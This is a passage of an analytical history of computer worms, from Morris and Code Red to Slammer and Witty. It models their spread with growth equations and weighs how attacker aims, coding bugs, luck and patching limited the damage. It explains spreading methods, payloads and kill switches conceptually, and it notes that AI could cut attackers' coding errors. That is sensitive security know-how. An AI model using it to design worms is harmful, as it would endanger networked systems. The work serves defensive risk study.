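# What limited the damage of computer worms: attackers' aims, coding errors and luck, or defense

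## How a worm spreads and what can limit its damage

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without its author breaking into each machine. Two researchers at Xerox introduced the name in 1982 for harmless maintenance programs that travelled around a local network. Worms became widely known in 1988, when the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped, infected several thousand machines and disrupted communication across the internet. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that reached thousands to tens of millions of machines. In 2017, North Korea released WannaCry and Russia released NotPetya. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates their damage at roughly $1 billion and $10 billion respectively, which may make them the costliest cyberattacks so far.

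In 2004, the security researchers Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson estimated that the worst plausible worm attack on the United States would do $50 billion of damage, though they admitted the estimate was crude (Bekker 2004, *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*). Halstead and Righetti think that worst-case versions of the two 2017 worms could have done something like $100 billion of damage worldwide. The attackers' aims, errors in their code, chance, and defense may each have kept the real outbreaks below such figures. It matters which of these limited the damage, because a more capable or more malicious attacker would not be held back by all four.

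A dental practice's front-desk computer might share the appointment book with a machine in the treatment room through a file-sharing program that has a flaw. A malformed message makes the program run whatever instructions the message contains. This flaw is a vulnerability, and code that takes advantage of it is an exploit. A worm carrying the exploit arrives over the internet, starts running, and tries to spread to other addresses, perhaps including one that belongs to a bakery in another country. Anything else the worm does, such as encrypting the appointment book and demanding money, is its payload. The software's maker can publish an update, or patch, that closes the flaw wherever someone installs it. Until the maker learns of the flaw, no patch can exist, and the vulnerability is called a zero-day. A firewall or mail system may also protect the practice by blocking the worm's messages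 before they arrive, which is called filtering. Finally, a worm may have a kill switch, a condition in its code that makes it stop, such as receiving a reply from a certain web address.

Halstead and Righetti define two narrower terms. A data-damaging worm wipes, encrypts or corrupts data on many machines. An elite exploit needs no action by the user, gives the attacker remote control with at least an administrator's powers, and works on over ten million machines.

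### Kinds of worm and kinds of attacker

*A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) classifies worms by how they find targets, how they travel, what activates them, what payload they carry and who would release them. The most common way to find targets is scanning, which in its simplest form means trying random addresses. A worm can instead use a list prepared by the attacker, query a directory such as a list of online game servers, or read addresses stored on the machine it has infected. A passive worm waits for victims to contact it, which is slow but produces none of the unusual traffic that reveals a scanning worm.

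Some worms send their whole code along with the exploit, some fetch the main part over a second connection, and some hide in ordinary traffic. A worm's speed depends heavily on what starts it running. An email worm may wait hours for somebody to open an attachment, and others wait for a restart or a scheduled software update. The fastest worms exploit a service that is always on and start running as soon as they arrive.

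Weaver and colleagues observed that the most common payload by far was none at all, or one that did not work. Their explanation is that a bug in the spreading code usually stops a worm from spreading, while a bug in the payload does not. The well-known outbreaks are therefore a biased sample. Most worms that failed to spread never became outbreaks, so a history of famous worms will undercount the bugs that stopped worms early and overcount the bugs that left a successful worm harmless.

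They list plausible motives for attackers, from curiosity and showing off through commercial advantage, extortion and protest to terrorism and war between states, but don't say how common each one is. They thought a truly destructive, optimized worm takes patience and meticulousness that are uncommon among the people who might want to release one.

### The growth equation

Suppose that N machines on the internet have the vulnerability and that I of them already carry the worm. Early on, each infected machine finds β vulnerable machines an hour. Later, more and more of the machines it finds are infected already, and only the fraction 1 − I/N of its finds adds a new victim. The number of infected machines therefore grows at the rate

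dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

Epidemiologists had long used this equation for infectious disease, and Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted it to the Code Red worm of 2001. Its solution is

I/N = e^(β(t − T)) / (1 + e^(β(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which the worm has half of the machines. Plotted against time this gives an S. While I is small the bracket in the growth equation is close to 1, and the infection doubles at regular intervals. Growth is fastest at the halfway point and then falls away as the worm runs out of new machines to find.

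The older and still common form of internet address allows 2³² addresses, about 4.3 billion. If a worm scans them at random, each try hits a vulnerable machine with probability N/2³². A copy that tries r addresses an hour therefore has β = rN/2³², as Moore, Shannon and colleagues set out in *Internet Quarantine* (2003). With a million vulnerable machines and ten tries a second, β is about 8.4 an hour. The infection then doubles every five minutes and, starting from a single machine, reaches half of the million in about an hour and forty minutes.

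The equation so far assumes that an infected machine stays infected. In practice owners clean, patch or unplug their machines. If they remove a fraction γ of the infected machines each hour, and S is the number of machines still vulnerable and not yet infected, then

dI/dt = βI(S/N) − γI

The outbreak grows only while βS/N is larger than γ, meaning that the worm infects machines faster than their owners remove them. Below that threshold the worm dies out, even though vulnerable machines remain.

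Zou, Gong and Towsley's *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (2002) added two refinements. Owners also patch machines that the worm has not reached, which reduces the number of susceptible machines, S, and a large worm can congest routers with its own traffic, which lowers the infection rate, β, during the outbreak. They concluded that the simple equation always overestimates a worm's spread and damage. Their version fits the data better, but they chose its parameters after the outbreak to make it fit and had no way to set them in advance for the next worm.

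### Where each limit acts

A worm's damage is the number of machines it ever infected, including those later cleaned, multiplied by the average harm per machine. That average probably falls as infections rise, so ten times the infections would cause less than ten times the loss. Halstead and Righetti point out that a company may have to shut down once a tenth of its computers are out of action, so losing the rest adds little, and that cleaning 100 million machines need not cost a hundred times as much as cleaning one million.

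The attacker's aim affects both factors. The choice of payload sets the harm per machine, and a worm built for one country or one kind of equipment has a smaller N. Coding errors can also affect either factor, by changing β or making the payload fail, and they can raise or lower the damage. Chance often takes the form of an early stop, partway along the S-curve. A stop that the worm's author wrote into the code can't be predicted from a growth equation, and Zou and colleagues note that somebody has to read the code to find it.

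Patching reduces the number of machines a worm can infect and also slows its spread. If 80% of the million machines in the example have the patch when the worm appears, N falls to 200,000. β falls by the same factor, to about 1.7 an hour, because random tries hit fewer vulnerable machines. Doubling then takes 25 minutes instead of five, and the worm needs more than seven hours to infect half of the 200,000 vulnerable machines.

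Filtering affects only β. *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) derives from the same equation that the time a worm needs to reach any given share of its targets is inversely proportional to the rate at which infected machines scan, so limiting that rate slows the worm. Moore and colleagues thought that a cap on how fast each computer may contact new addresses could, if everybody adopted it, slow a worm by up to a factor of ten, but the growth would still be exponential. Slower spread reduces the final number of victims only if people use the extra time to patch and clean machines, or if β falls below the removal threshold.

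Once an outbreak has begun, defenders respond mainly through removal (the γ term) and late patching. The weakness of this response is that it is slow. Moore and colleagues estimated that designing and testing a security update takes days. A coordinated response, in which companies, researchers and governments work together against one outbreak, can use several of these methods at once, which makes its separate contribution hard to measure.

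### How to assign credit

One way to measure how much a limit reduced a worm's damage is to divide the damage expected without the limit by the damage that occurred. This ratio is the limit's multiplier.

Suppose again that a million machines are vulnerable. Patching protects 80% of them, and the worm stops by luck after infecting 10% of the remaining 200,000, or 20,000 machines. The harm per machine is the same throughout.

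| Limits in place | Machines hit | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and stop | 20,000 | – |
| Patch only | 200,000 | 10 (for the stop) |
| Stop only | 100,000 | 5 (for the patch) |
| Neither | 1,000,000 | 50 (for both) |

These figures cannot be split into separate percentages for luck and patching, because the two limits protected many of the same machines. Compared with a world that had neither limit, the stop alone would save 900,000 machines and the patch alone 800,000. Those add up to 1.7 million, although there are only one million machines. The sum counts 720,000 machines twice, because they had the patch and the worm would have stopped before reaching them anyway.

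Epidemiologists face the same problem. When several exposures contribute to a disease, the fractions of cases attributable to each may add up to more than 100%, as *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes. *Sufficient component cause simulations* describes the opposite case to the doubly protected machine, a patient who has more than one complete set of causes for the same illness, so removing one set may not prevent it.

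The multipliers in the table combine as 10 times 5 to give 50 only because the example assumes that the worm stops at 10% of the machines it can infect, with or without the patch. In reality, a worm is stopped at a particular time. At ten tries a second, the worm facing patched machines reaches 10% just under six hours after release. Without the patch, it would have infected practically all of the million machines in under three hours, so a stop at hour six would have prevented no infections. On those assumptions, the patch reduces infections by a factor of 50 instead of 5, the stop still reduces them by a factor of 10, and the two together still reduce them by a factor of 50. Much of the reduction that looked like luck depended on the patch having slowed the worm first.

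A multiplier also depends on what we assume would have happened without the limit. This is fairly clear for a patch, since the machines would have been vulnerable without it, but not for an attacker's modest aim. A worm with no payload could have carried one that sends spam or one that wipes disks, and the multiplier for restraint would be small in the first case and enormous in the second.

### Luck and intention

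People use "luck" for at least three things in accounts of worms. The first is an attacker's mistake, such as a bug that cripples the payload. This is lucky for the victims, but it comes from the attacker's lack of skill or testing, and a better programmer would make fewer such mistakes. Halstead and Righetti expect that future AI could reduce these errors. The second is a defender's chance discovery, as when a researcher found and set off WannaCry's kill switch seven hours into the attack. How much of that was chance depends on how many people were looking and what they were looking for. The third is a victim's accidental escape. NotPetya nearly wiped all the data of the shipping company Maersk, but a blackout in Ghana had happened to spare a backup server there. Such an escape can save one firm without limiting the rest of the outbreak.

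Because scanning is random, chance also affects how quickly a worm spreads. Moore and colleagues simulated the same worm a hundred times and found that after four hours it had infected 55% of the vulnerable machines on average, but about 80% at the 95th percentile, because some runs made lucky hits early. Zou and colleagues also ran a hundred simulations and saw almost no variation. They started with ten infected machines and gave each copy nearly the same delay between early infection attempts, which would have removed most of the variation that Moore and colleagues found. Early luck moves the S-curve forward or back in time, but it changes the final number of infections only if something else is about to stop the worm.

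Attackers do not intend all the harm they do. The people behind the Yaha email worm, who claimed to support Indian causes, intended harm to Pakistani government websites and built the worm to attack them. An attacker may also foresee and accept harm without wanting it, such as the cost of cleaning every machine that a worm passes through on the way to its target. Other harm is unforeseen. The SirCam worm attached random files from its victims' disks to the emails it sent, and so leaked private documents in what Weaver and colleagues called inadvertent espionage.

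A modest aim limits the harm an attacker intends. It limits harm the attacker foresees but doesn't intend only if the attacker cares about bystanders, and it doesn't limit harm the attacker never thought of. Halstead and Righetti describe NotPetya as designed to limit its damage to Ukraine, yet it did severe harm in other countries. If its makers foresaw that harm and released the worm anyway, they were less restrained than the design suggests. Otherwise, the design was restrained but they had poor control over the worm.

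## Morris and Code Red: coding errors that raised and lowered the damage

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell University when he released his worm on November 2, 1988. A mistake in its design made it far more disruptive than he intended. In July 2001, a mistake in the first version of the Code Red worm kept it from spreading far, but a corrected version appeared a week later.

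### Why the Morris worm overloaded its hosts

Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without being noticed, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit decision that upheld his conviction. Several copies on one machine would slow it down and make the worm easier to notice, so he made the worm check for an existing copy. But a programmer could have defeated this check by making a clean machine answer that it already had one, so Morris made the worm copy itself one time in seven even when it got that answer. He underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine, and the copies piled up until many machines crashed or stopped responding.

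The code worked a little differently from the court's description. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* goes through source code that programmers reconstructed from captured copies. Each new copy started running, then looked for another copy on the same machine. If it found one, one of the two, chosen at random, marked itself for shutdown. On average, one in seven new copies skipped this step and took no part in later checks, so no other copy could remove them. Seeley calls these copies immortal.

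The number of immortal copies on a machine therefore grew with the number of times the worm infected it. The worm attacked one site at the University of Utah nearly 150 times through its mail program alone. If all of those attacks had succeeded against a single machine, and the coin toss had worked perfectly for every copy that took part, the machine would still have ended up with about 21 immortal copies. Exempting only one copy in a hundred from the coin toss would have delayed the overload but not prevented it. Morris had counted on restarts to clear out the copies, since switching a machine off killed the worm, but people typically did that only every week or two.

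The Morris worm had other faults besides the one-in-seven rule. A copy chosen to quit still went through several rounds of password guessing before it stopped. New copies didn't know which machines their parents had infected, so they attacked the parent's machine again. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an analysis from MIT, also describes timing errors. If several copies reached a clean machine within seconds of each other, one would answer later arrivals, and the others would stop checking and become permanent. The exchange between two copies could also time out on a slow or busy machine, with the same result, so overload could disable the check meant to prevent it.

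The worm reached the main computer of Utah's computer science department at 8:49 p.m. Pacific time. The computer's load, a measure of how many jobs are waiting for the processor, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of night. Half an hour later it was 5. By 77 minutes after the worm arrived, the machine had reached its limit of 100 active processes and nobody could use it. An administrator killed the copies, but within 21 minutes new ones had pushed the load to 27, and he shut the machine down.

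Reinfection made the worm spread faster, because each extra copy also searched for victims. But Eichin and Rochlis thought the flawed check was critical to the worm's eventual failure, because people noticed the load and fought back. Whether such a flaw helps or hurts victims overall depends on the payload. This worm had none, so the harm consisted of overloaded machines and the work of cleaning them. A working check would have prevented most of the overload, though administrators would still have had to remove the worm once they found it. If the worm had been built to erase files after a month, the same flaw would have saved a great deal of data by revealing the worm within hours.

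### What Morris intended and what it cost

The Second Circuit described Morris's goal as demonstrating how weak network security was. The code is consistent with that goal. Seeley found that the worm deleted no files except its own, changed no existing programs, left nothing behind for later use, and did not send the passwords it guessed back to Morris. But the lack of a payload doesn't prove why he left one out, and he released the worm from a computer at MIT to hide where it came from. His conviction doesn't settle whether he meant to cause damage, because the court held that the law required proof only that he meant to enter the computers without authorization.

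Some of Morris's errors and omissions also reduced the number of infections. The worm attacked some computers by sending an overlong request to the finger service, which gave out information about a computer's users. It carried a version of this attack for VAX computers but none for Sun-3 workstations, although the Sun-3 service was just as vulnerable. To save time, the worm sometimes skipped machines that refused certain kinds of remote login, including some mail servers that it could have infected.

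There is little evidence for the usual figure of 6,000 machines infected by the Morris worm. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that nobody had made an official count. MIT estimated that the worm had infected 10% of its own machines, and the press reportedly applied that share to the whole internet, which had about 60,000 computers. But the proportion of vulnerable machines varied from site to site. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate. However, Eichin and Rochlis quote a message reporting that the worm had reached most of Stanford's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If that was right, Stanford alone had more than 1,000 infections, the low end of the Harvard researcher's estimate.

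The same Harvard researcher estimated the cost at $100,000 to $10 million, and GAO repeated that range without making an official estimate of its own. The bottom of the range must be too low, because NASA's Ames Research Center and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory alone put their losses at $72,500 and $100,000, mostly for staff time. The Second Circuit gave only a cost per site, from $200 to more than $53,000.

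The Morris worm did no permanent damage, but computer experts told GAO that with slight changes it could have erased files or secretly altered them for weeks. This suggests that Morris's choice of payload limited the harm far more than any defense did.

### The volunteers and the broken network

Defenders had missed earlier chances to stop the worm. Several people had told the programmers at Berkeley, who wrote much of the affected software, about the debugging feature in their mail program that the worm later exploited, but Sun's standard version still had it switched on in 1988. Earlier that year, an administrator at Santa Cruz had warned Berkeley about the flaw in its finger service, but the people there did not realize how serious it was.

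Once the worm was loose, university programmers did most of the work against it, and government staff did little. Programmers at Berkeley worked out the mail attack by 8:40 p.m., about an hour and a half after the worm infected the university's network gateway. One of them, Keith Bostic, posted a repair for the mail program at 2:54 the next morning and one for the finger service at 7:18 that evening. Teams at Berkeley and MIT exchanged their reconstructions of the code and had taken the whole program apart by the morning of November 4. Most sites were free of the worm that evening. Berkeley happened to be hosting a Unix workshop that week, which drew about 40 important administrators and backers but also kept them away from their own machines.

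Some of the remedies were simple. The worm had to compile part of its source code into a runnable program on every machine it entered, so renaming the compiler and linker, the programs that did this, stopped it. Creating a directory with a particular name where the worm built its files also stopped it. But administrators had to hear about these remedies, and many had disconnected from the network.

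Eichin and Rochlis call the decision to shut down mail service a serious mistake. The shutdown did not stop the worm, which could still enter through finger or with guessed passwords, and it blocked the instructions for removing it. It also kept warnings from reaching machines further along the mail route. Disconnecting a site completely protected uninfected machines much better, but GAO found that this also slowed the spread of fixes.

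When Morris saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who posted an anonymous message at 12:34 a.m. Pacific time explaining how to block the worm. The message was the first to describe the attack on finger, almost 19 hours before Bostic posted his repair. Its delivery was so delayed that it hardly reached anybody. Eichin and Rochlis put the delay at 20 hours, but the routing record they reprint shows that one relay held the message for almost 47 hours, which agrees with Seeley's account that delivery took nearly two days.

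The court blamed a clogged network for this, but Seeley reports that administrators had shut the relay down to combat the worm. If he is right, the defenders blocked some of the most useful help they could have had. The other failures came from having no agreed way to respond. GAO heard that people did not know where to report the worm and received conflicting advice about fixes. A Berkeley programmer worked out the finger attack at 5:07 a.m., but his colleague did not notice the message he sent for 12 hours.

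### Code Red's two versions

Code Red attacked a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server software. The security company eEye disclosed the flaw on June 18, 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The worm appeared on July 12. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy (2002) tracked it by recording unsolicited traffic to a largely unused block of 1/256 of all internet addresses.

A computer normally produces random numbers with a formula that calculates each number from the one before. The starting number is called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Code Red ran 100 parallel threads, nearly all of which used such sequences to choose addresses to attack. In version 1 the author had fixed the seeds, so every infected machine went through the same lists of addresses from the beginning. New copies retried addresses that older copies had already tried, and only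 the copy furthest down the lists could find new victims. As a result, the number of infections grew roughly linearly instead of exponentially.

Moore and colleagues confirmed this by reproducing the lists from the worm's code. They found that 23 of the early addresses fell inside the block they were monitoring, and infected machines had tried exactly those 23. The first three machines to try them were not on any of the lists, which suggested that the attacker had broken into those machines separately and started the worm there.

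Version 2, which used a different random seed on each machine, began spreading at about 10:00 UTC on July 19 and infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. Staniford and colleagues estimated that each infected machine initially found about 1.8 others an hour, so the number of infected machines doubled every 23 minutes. At that rate, a single machine would have found only about 300 others in the week from July 12 to July 19. Version 1 may have done somewhat better, because a fast machine could overtake the leading copy, but its fixed seed probably still reduced infections by a factor of several hundred or more.

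The two versions of Code Red make a good natural experiment because they attacked the same flaw a week apart with almost the same code. Moore and colleagues describe them as identical except for the seed. Staniford and colleagues mention two other changes: the second version stopped defacing websites and added an attack on the White House site. This disagreement matters little for the worm's speed, since defacement used at most one of the 100 threads.

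Other differences between the two outbreaks are harder to correct for. Owners had another week to patch before version 2 appeared, so the comparison may understate the effect of the seed alone. Version 2 may also have started on more than three machines, and each doubling of the starting number would have brought the outbreak forward by 23 minutes. Such a head start cannot explain the difference between linear and exponential growth.

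The two versions of Code Red differed most in how much time they had to spread. Both spread only from the 1st to the 19th of the month. If version 1 had worked properly on July 12, it would have had more than a week, and at version 2's speed it could have reached almost every vulnerable machine. Version 2 had just 14 hours. The error in version 1 therefore still limited the damage after someone had corrected it, because most of that month's time for spreading had passed.

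The count of 359,000 is also imprecise, although it is far better than any figure available for Morris. It counts addresses, and many internet providers change a computer's address from time to time, so one machine can be counted more than once. In August, Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses spreading the worm over two weeks but no more than 143,000 active in any ten minutes. This overcounting should be much smaller over a single day. The count also misses some infected machines, because those on a home or office network can share one public address.

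### The White House attack and the stop date

Code Red was meant to make infected machines flood the White House website with traffic from the 20th to the 28th of each month. According to Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, the worm's author had written in the site's numeric address instead of its name, which computers use to look up the address. SpaceDaily reported that the White House webmaster heard about the plan and changed the address. Visitors could still reach the site by name, but the worm still had the old address. It checked for a web server there before attacking, and because none answered, it did not send the flood.

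Two of the author's design choices made the defense easy, but somebody still had to read the code and act in time. Programmers at eEye began taking the worm apart on July 13. If Moore and colleagues are right that version 1 already contained the White House attack, its slow spread gave defenders almost a week to learn about the target before version 2 infected machines across the internet that were ready to attack it. Moore and Shannon concluded that luck, "rather than proactive diligence", was keeping the internet stable. In a 2001 post to network operators, *we should all be uncomfortable with the extent to which luck*, claffy asked whether anybody expected the next version to repeat the worm's weaknesses or to leave the hard drive alone.

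Code Red stopped spreading at midnight UTC on July 20. How many infections this prevented depends on how many vulnerable machines remained uninfected. Staniford and colleagues thought the worm had almost run out of targets several hours earlier, in which case the stop prevented few infections. Zou and colleagues estimated that it had infected only about 60% of the vulnerable machines online by 19:00 UTC. If they are right, the stop prevented more infections, though patching and congestion had already slowed the worm.

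The stop was temporary. Some infected computers had the wrong date, so the worm kept spreading from them and could start again elsewhere on August 1. Restarting a machine removed the worm from its memory but did not fix the flaw it had exploited.

### Separating congestion from human action

Zou and colleagues built their two-factor model to explain why Code Red's traffic fell during its last hours, which the simple growth equation cannot do. The model adds late patching and congestion to the growth equation with removal. Owners protect machines that the worm has not yet reached at the rate

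dQ/dt = μ·S·J/N

where Q is the number protected in this way and J is the number of machines ever infected. More infections mean more publicity and so more patching. The effect of congestion is in the infection rate itself:

β(t) = β₀(1 − I/N)³

The power of three gives congestion a large effect. When 30% of the machines are spreading the worm, each tries new victims at about a third of the original effective rate, and when half are spreading it, the rate falls to one eighth. This adds to the usual slowdown as uninfected machines run out.

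Zou and colleagues simulated the worm on a million machines under four conditions: congestion alone, human action alone, both, and neither. With both, growth began to slow when the worm had infected only about half of the machines, much earlier than in the simple model. The two-factor model also produced the drop in active machines towards the end of the day, because people removed infected machines faster than the worm infected new ones.

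There was independent evidence for both congestion and countermeasures. A router manufacturer reported that Code Red's traffic had exhausted the memory of some routers and made them restart, and people were downloading the patch, cleaning machines and filtering traffic. But Zou and colleagues did not measure how much congestion slowed the worm. Since they fitted both effects to the same curve, a model with less congestion and more patching might have matched it too, so their model does not establish how much each contributed to the slowdown.

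The worm's own timer may have caused part of what was measured as human response. Zou and colleagues noted that more than 150,000 infected machines had gone silent before midnight. Moore and colleagues found that most of the machines that went silent that day did so in its last hour, which they attributed to the programmed stop. Computers with fast clocks would have stopped early without anyone cleaning them.

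The scanning that congested networks and slowed the worm also harmed people who did not have the vulnerable software. Printers, routers and modems with a web interface crashed or restarted when the worm tried to infect them, even though it could not run on them.

### Patching after the outbreak

Each day between July 24 and August 28, Moore and colleagues tested a random sample of 10,000 of the addresses infected on July 19 to see whether the machines there still had the flaw. During the last week of July, the patched share rose by an average of only 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage and warnings that the worm would return on August 1. After it returned, the share rose from 32% to 64%. Some of that increase may have been a response to Code Red II, an unrelated worm that began attacking the same flaw on August 4.

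Many owners probably did not know they had anything to patch. The number of active infected machines rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell as people went home. This pattern is unusual for web servers, so Moore and colleagues suspected that many of the machines were office computers running IIS without their users' knowledge. By August 14, owners had patched 66% of the infected machines in the United Kingdom and 60% in the United States, but only 20% in South Korea and 13% in China. Patching could also fail, because the worm sometimes reinfected a machine while its owner was installing the update.

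Patching still weakened the second outbreak. Staniford and colleagues estimated that each infected machine found about 0.7 others an hour on August 1, compared with 1.8 in July. The code was the same, so the number of vulnerable machines had apparently fallen by about 60%. This is much more than the 32% fall in Moore and colleagues' survey. The survey covered only machines that the worm had infected in July, whose owners may have been less careful than average. Filtering and machines that people had switched off would also have slowed the spread.

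The slower worm infected about 275,000 addresses on August 1, down less than a quarter from 359,000 on July 19, although it now had a full day to spread. Patching slowed the worm more than it reduced the number of machines it eventually reached.

### When somebody else can correct the error

The teams at MIT and Berkeley saw in 1988 that a mistake in a released worm might protect people only temporarily. They kept their reconstruction of the Morris worm's code private because they feared someone would add a destructive payload and release it again before administrators had fixed the flaws. This could only slow such a person down, since every infected machine had received a copy of the program.

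The feared correction did happen with Code Red, but it helped the worm spread and left its payload mild. Moore and colleagues could not say who had written the worm, and version 2 may have come from the original author or from someone else. The change was small, and a week later most of the machines the worm could infect were still open to it. Morris's check failed in several ways, so correcting it would have taken more work, and most sites had removed his worm within two days.

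Zou and colleagues note that Code Red could not infect computers running Windows NT, because its exploit jumped to a memory address that was wrong for that system. Version 2 kept this error. A worm can also be very effective despite an error, as Slammer was in 2003 despite its random-number flaw. Code Red II's author wrote new code to exploit the same software vulnerability as Code Red instead of repairing the old worm, and each machine it infected was left open to anyone who wanted to take control of it.

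## Slammer and Witty: outbreaks too fast for any human response

The Slammer worm appeared in January 2003 and within ten minutes had infected most of the machines it could reach. The Witty worm of March 2004 took about 45 minutes and also destroyed data on its victims' disks. People could do almost nothing in that time to reduce the number of infections, so whatever limited it was either in place before the release or part of the worm itself.

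### How Slammer spread

Slammer attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software and its smaller desktop version. A single message could infect a machine, so Slammer did not need to wait for replies. Code Red had to open a connection to each address first, and its threads spent most of their time waiting for machines that never answered. Slammer was 376 bytes, about a tenth the size of Code Red, and each copy sent out its code as fast as the machine and its network connection allowed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second early in the outbreak, and reports that the fastest copy observed tried 26,000.

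The worm began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, January 25. During the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to the same team's earlier report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). Code Red had taken 23 to 37 minutes to double, depending on the estimate. After about three minutes, the copies together were trying 55 million addresses a second, and within ten minutes they had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines.

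The monitors recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, which Moore and colleagues treat as a lower bound. The growth equation also suggests a higher number, about 88,000 vulnerable machines, if each copy tried 4,000 addresses a second and infections doubled every 8.5 seconds.

The worm's author may not have planned this speed. Weaver and colleagues call it an inadvertent side effect of fitting the whole worm into one packet, since a simple loop that keeps sending such a packet will use all the available bandwidth.

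### Why filtering did not reduce infections

Many sites began blocking Slammer's packets within an hour. The worm was unusually easy to filter because its packets were distinctive and used a port, or numbered channel, that carried little other important traffic. If it had attacked web servers through their usual port, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm. But even the earliest filters came long after Slammer had infected almost every vulnerable machine, and Moore and colleagues concluded that filtering "did nothing to limit the worm's spread".

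Filtering shortened the disruption, which mattered because most of the harm came from the worm's traffic. One infected machine could fill its site's connection to the internet and cut off every other computer there. The flood of packets to new addresses also crashed routers. Airlines cancelled flights, part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, and emergency operators in Bellevue, Washington, lost the terminals they used to enter data.

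This traffic also revealed the worm. Moore and colleagues pointed out that a more sophisticated version could have stopped scanning after ten minutes and stayed hidden on more than 75,000 machines. Defenders would then have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many infected machines. As with the Morris worm, excessive activity caused most of the damage but also led people to clean up infected machines.

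### What limited the harm from Slammer

Slammer's lack of a destructive payload probably prevented the most damage. In the San Diego Supercomputer Center's *Sapphire/Slammer Worm Shatters Previous Speed Records for Spreading through the Internet* (2003), Nicholas Weaver said a slightly larger version could have erased its victims' hard drives. Instead, many owners disconnected their machines, installed the patch and restarted them with few ill effects. It is unknown whether the worm's author deliberately omitted a destructive payload. Nobody claimed responsibility, the code gave no clear sign of a motive, and much of the code came from an exploit somebody else had published.

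The number of vulnerable machines limited how many Slammer could infect. The security researcher David Litchfield had found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft released a patch before the flaw became public. Owners had months to install it, but Moore and colleagues did not estimate how many had done so, so the factor by which the patch reduced infections is unknown.

Congestion slowed the worm but probably saved few machines. At the early rate of 4,000 addresses a second each, 75,000 copies would have tried 300 million addresses a second. The measured peak was less than a fifth of that because the copies were competing for the same bandwidth, and later victims may also have had slower connections. According to the growth equation, the worm would have reached 90% of its targets in just under three minutes without any slowdown. Congestion may have added several minutes, but that still left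 too little time for anyone to respond.

The error in Slammer's random-number generator had even less effect. The worm calculated each new address by multiplying the previous number by one constant and adding another. Its author got the second constant wrong and also failed to clear a leftover value, which altered that constant further. Each copy therefore repeated a fixed sequence that contained only some of the internet's addresses.

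A similar weakness had crippled Code Red's first version because every copy started at the same place. Slammer's copies started from the number of milliseconds since their machine was last switched on, which scattered them across the different loops. Longer loops received proportionally more copies, so overall the worm tried all addresses about equally often. The San Diego Supercomputer Center reported that the mistakes had significantly reduced the worm's ability to spread. But *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (2003), the researchers' own announcement to network operators, says the bugs "did not slow the spread". They mainly made infected machines harder to count, since some copies never tried an address that the researchers were monitoring.

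Before Slammer, attackers had little reason to aim a scanning worm at software that ran on 20,000 machines or fewer, because a worm probing random addresses would seldom find one of them. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of that size in under an hour.

### Witty combined speed with destruction

In 2003, E-Commerce Times observed that worms either spread rapidly or did serious damage to data, and that none had done both equally well. The specialists it interviewed saw no technical obstacle to doing both and thought the limit was psychological, because most worm writers wanted notoriety and did not want to wreck the internet they used. One analyst said he would not be surprised if such a worm appeared the next day or in five years.

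Witty did both the following March. It attacked security products from Internet Security Systems (ISS), including the BlackICE firewall. eEye found the flaw on March 8, according to the timeline in Weaver and Ellis's *Analyzing the Attacker* (2004). ISS released a corrected version the next day, but the BlackICE release notes did not mention a security fix. eEye published the flaw on March 18, and Witty began spreading on the evening of March 19. By then the patch had existed for ten days, but users had known they needed it for only about a day.

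Like Slammer, Witty fit in one packet and sent copies of itself as fast as the connection allowed. After every 20,000 packets, it tried to overwrite a small random block on one of the machine's disks, and it repeated this until somebody restarted the machine or the machine crashed permanently. The worm's instructions, including those for damaging disks, were only 474 bytes long, which supports Weaver's view that Slammer's author could easily have added something similar.

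Witty infected at most 12,000 machines, according to Shannon and Moore (2004) in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*. It peaked after about 45 minutes, by which time it had infected most of the vulnerable machines. Shannon and Moore call it the first widespread internet worm with a destructive payload. That is true only if worms that relied on people reading their email are excluded, because Weaver and colleagues had already listed some, such as Klez, that erased files after a delay. Witty still showed that worm writers would not always choose between speed and destruction.

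In *The Witty Worm*, Schneier (2004) argued that the press was wrong to give the outbreak so little coverage. Witty infected few machines because few ran the vulnerable software, and it could infect only those with one particular version of a file. Even a worm with no coding errors could not have infected any others. If as many machines had been vulnerable to Witty as to Slammer, it would have had at least six times as many victims and, at the same scanning rate, would have found them six times as fast.

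This ceiling could reflect the attacker's aim or the flaws available to exploit. Weaver and Ellis suggested that the attacker may have wanted to hurt ISS by harming its customers, or to blind its products during some other attack. In that case, the attacker intended to hit only this small population. An attacker who wanted to damage as many disks as possible would have preferred a flaw in more popular software, but could not count on finding one that a single packet could exploit.

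Defense did little to limit the damage. Witty's victims had taken more care than most by installing security software, but the worm got in through that software. Shannon and Moore concluded that relying on users to install patches had "failed spectacularly".

### The addresses Witty missed

Weaver and Ellis found no significant bugs in Witty, but a year later Kumar, Paxson and Weaver reported one in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (2005). They worked backwards from packets that reached two monitoring systems to reconstruct the state of the random-number generator on individual infected machines.

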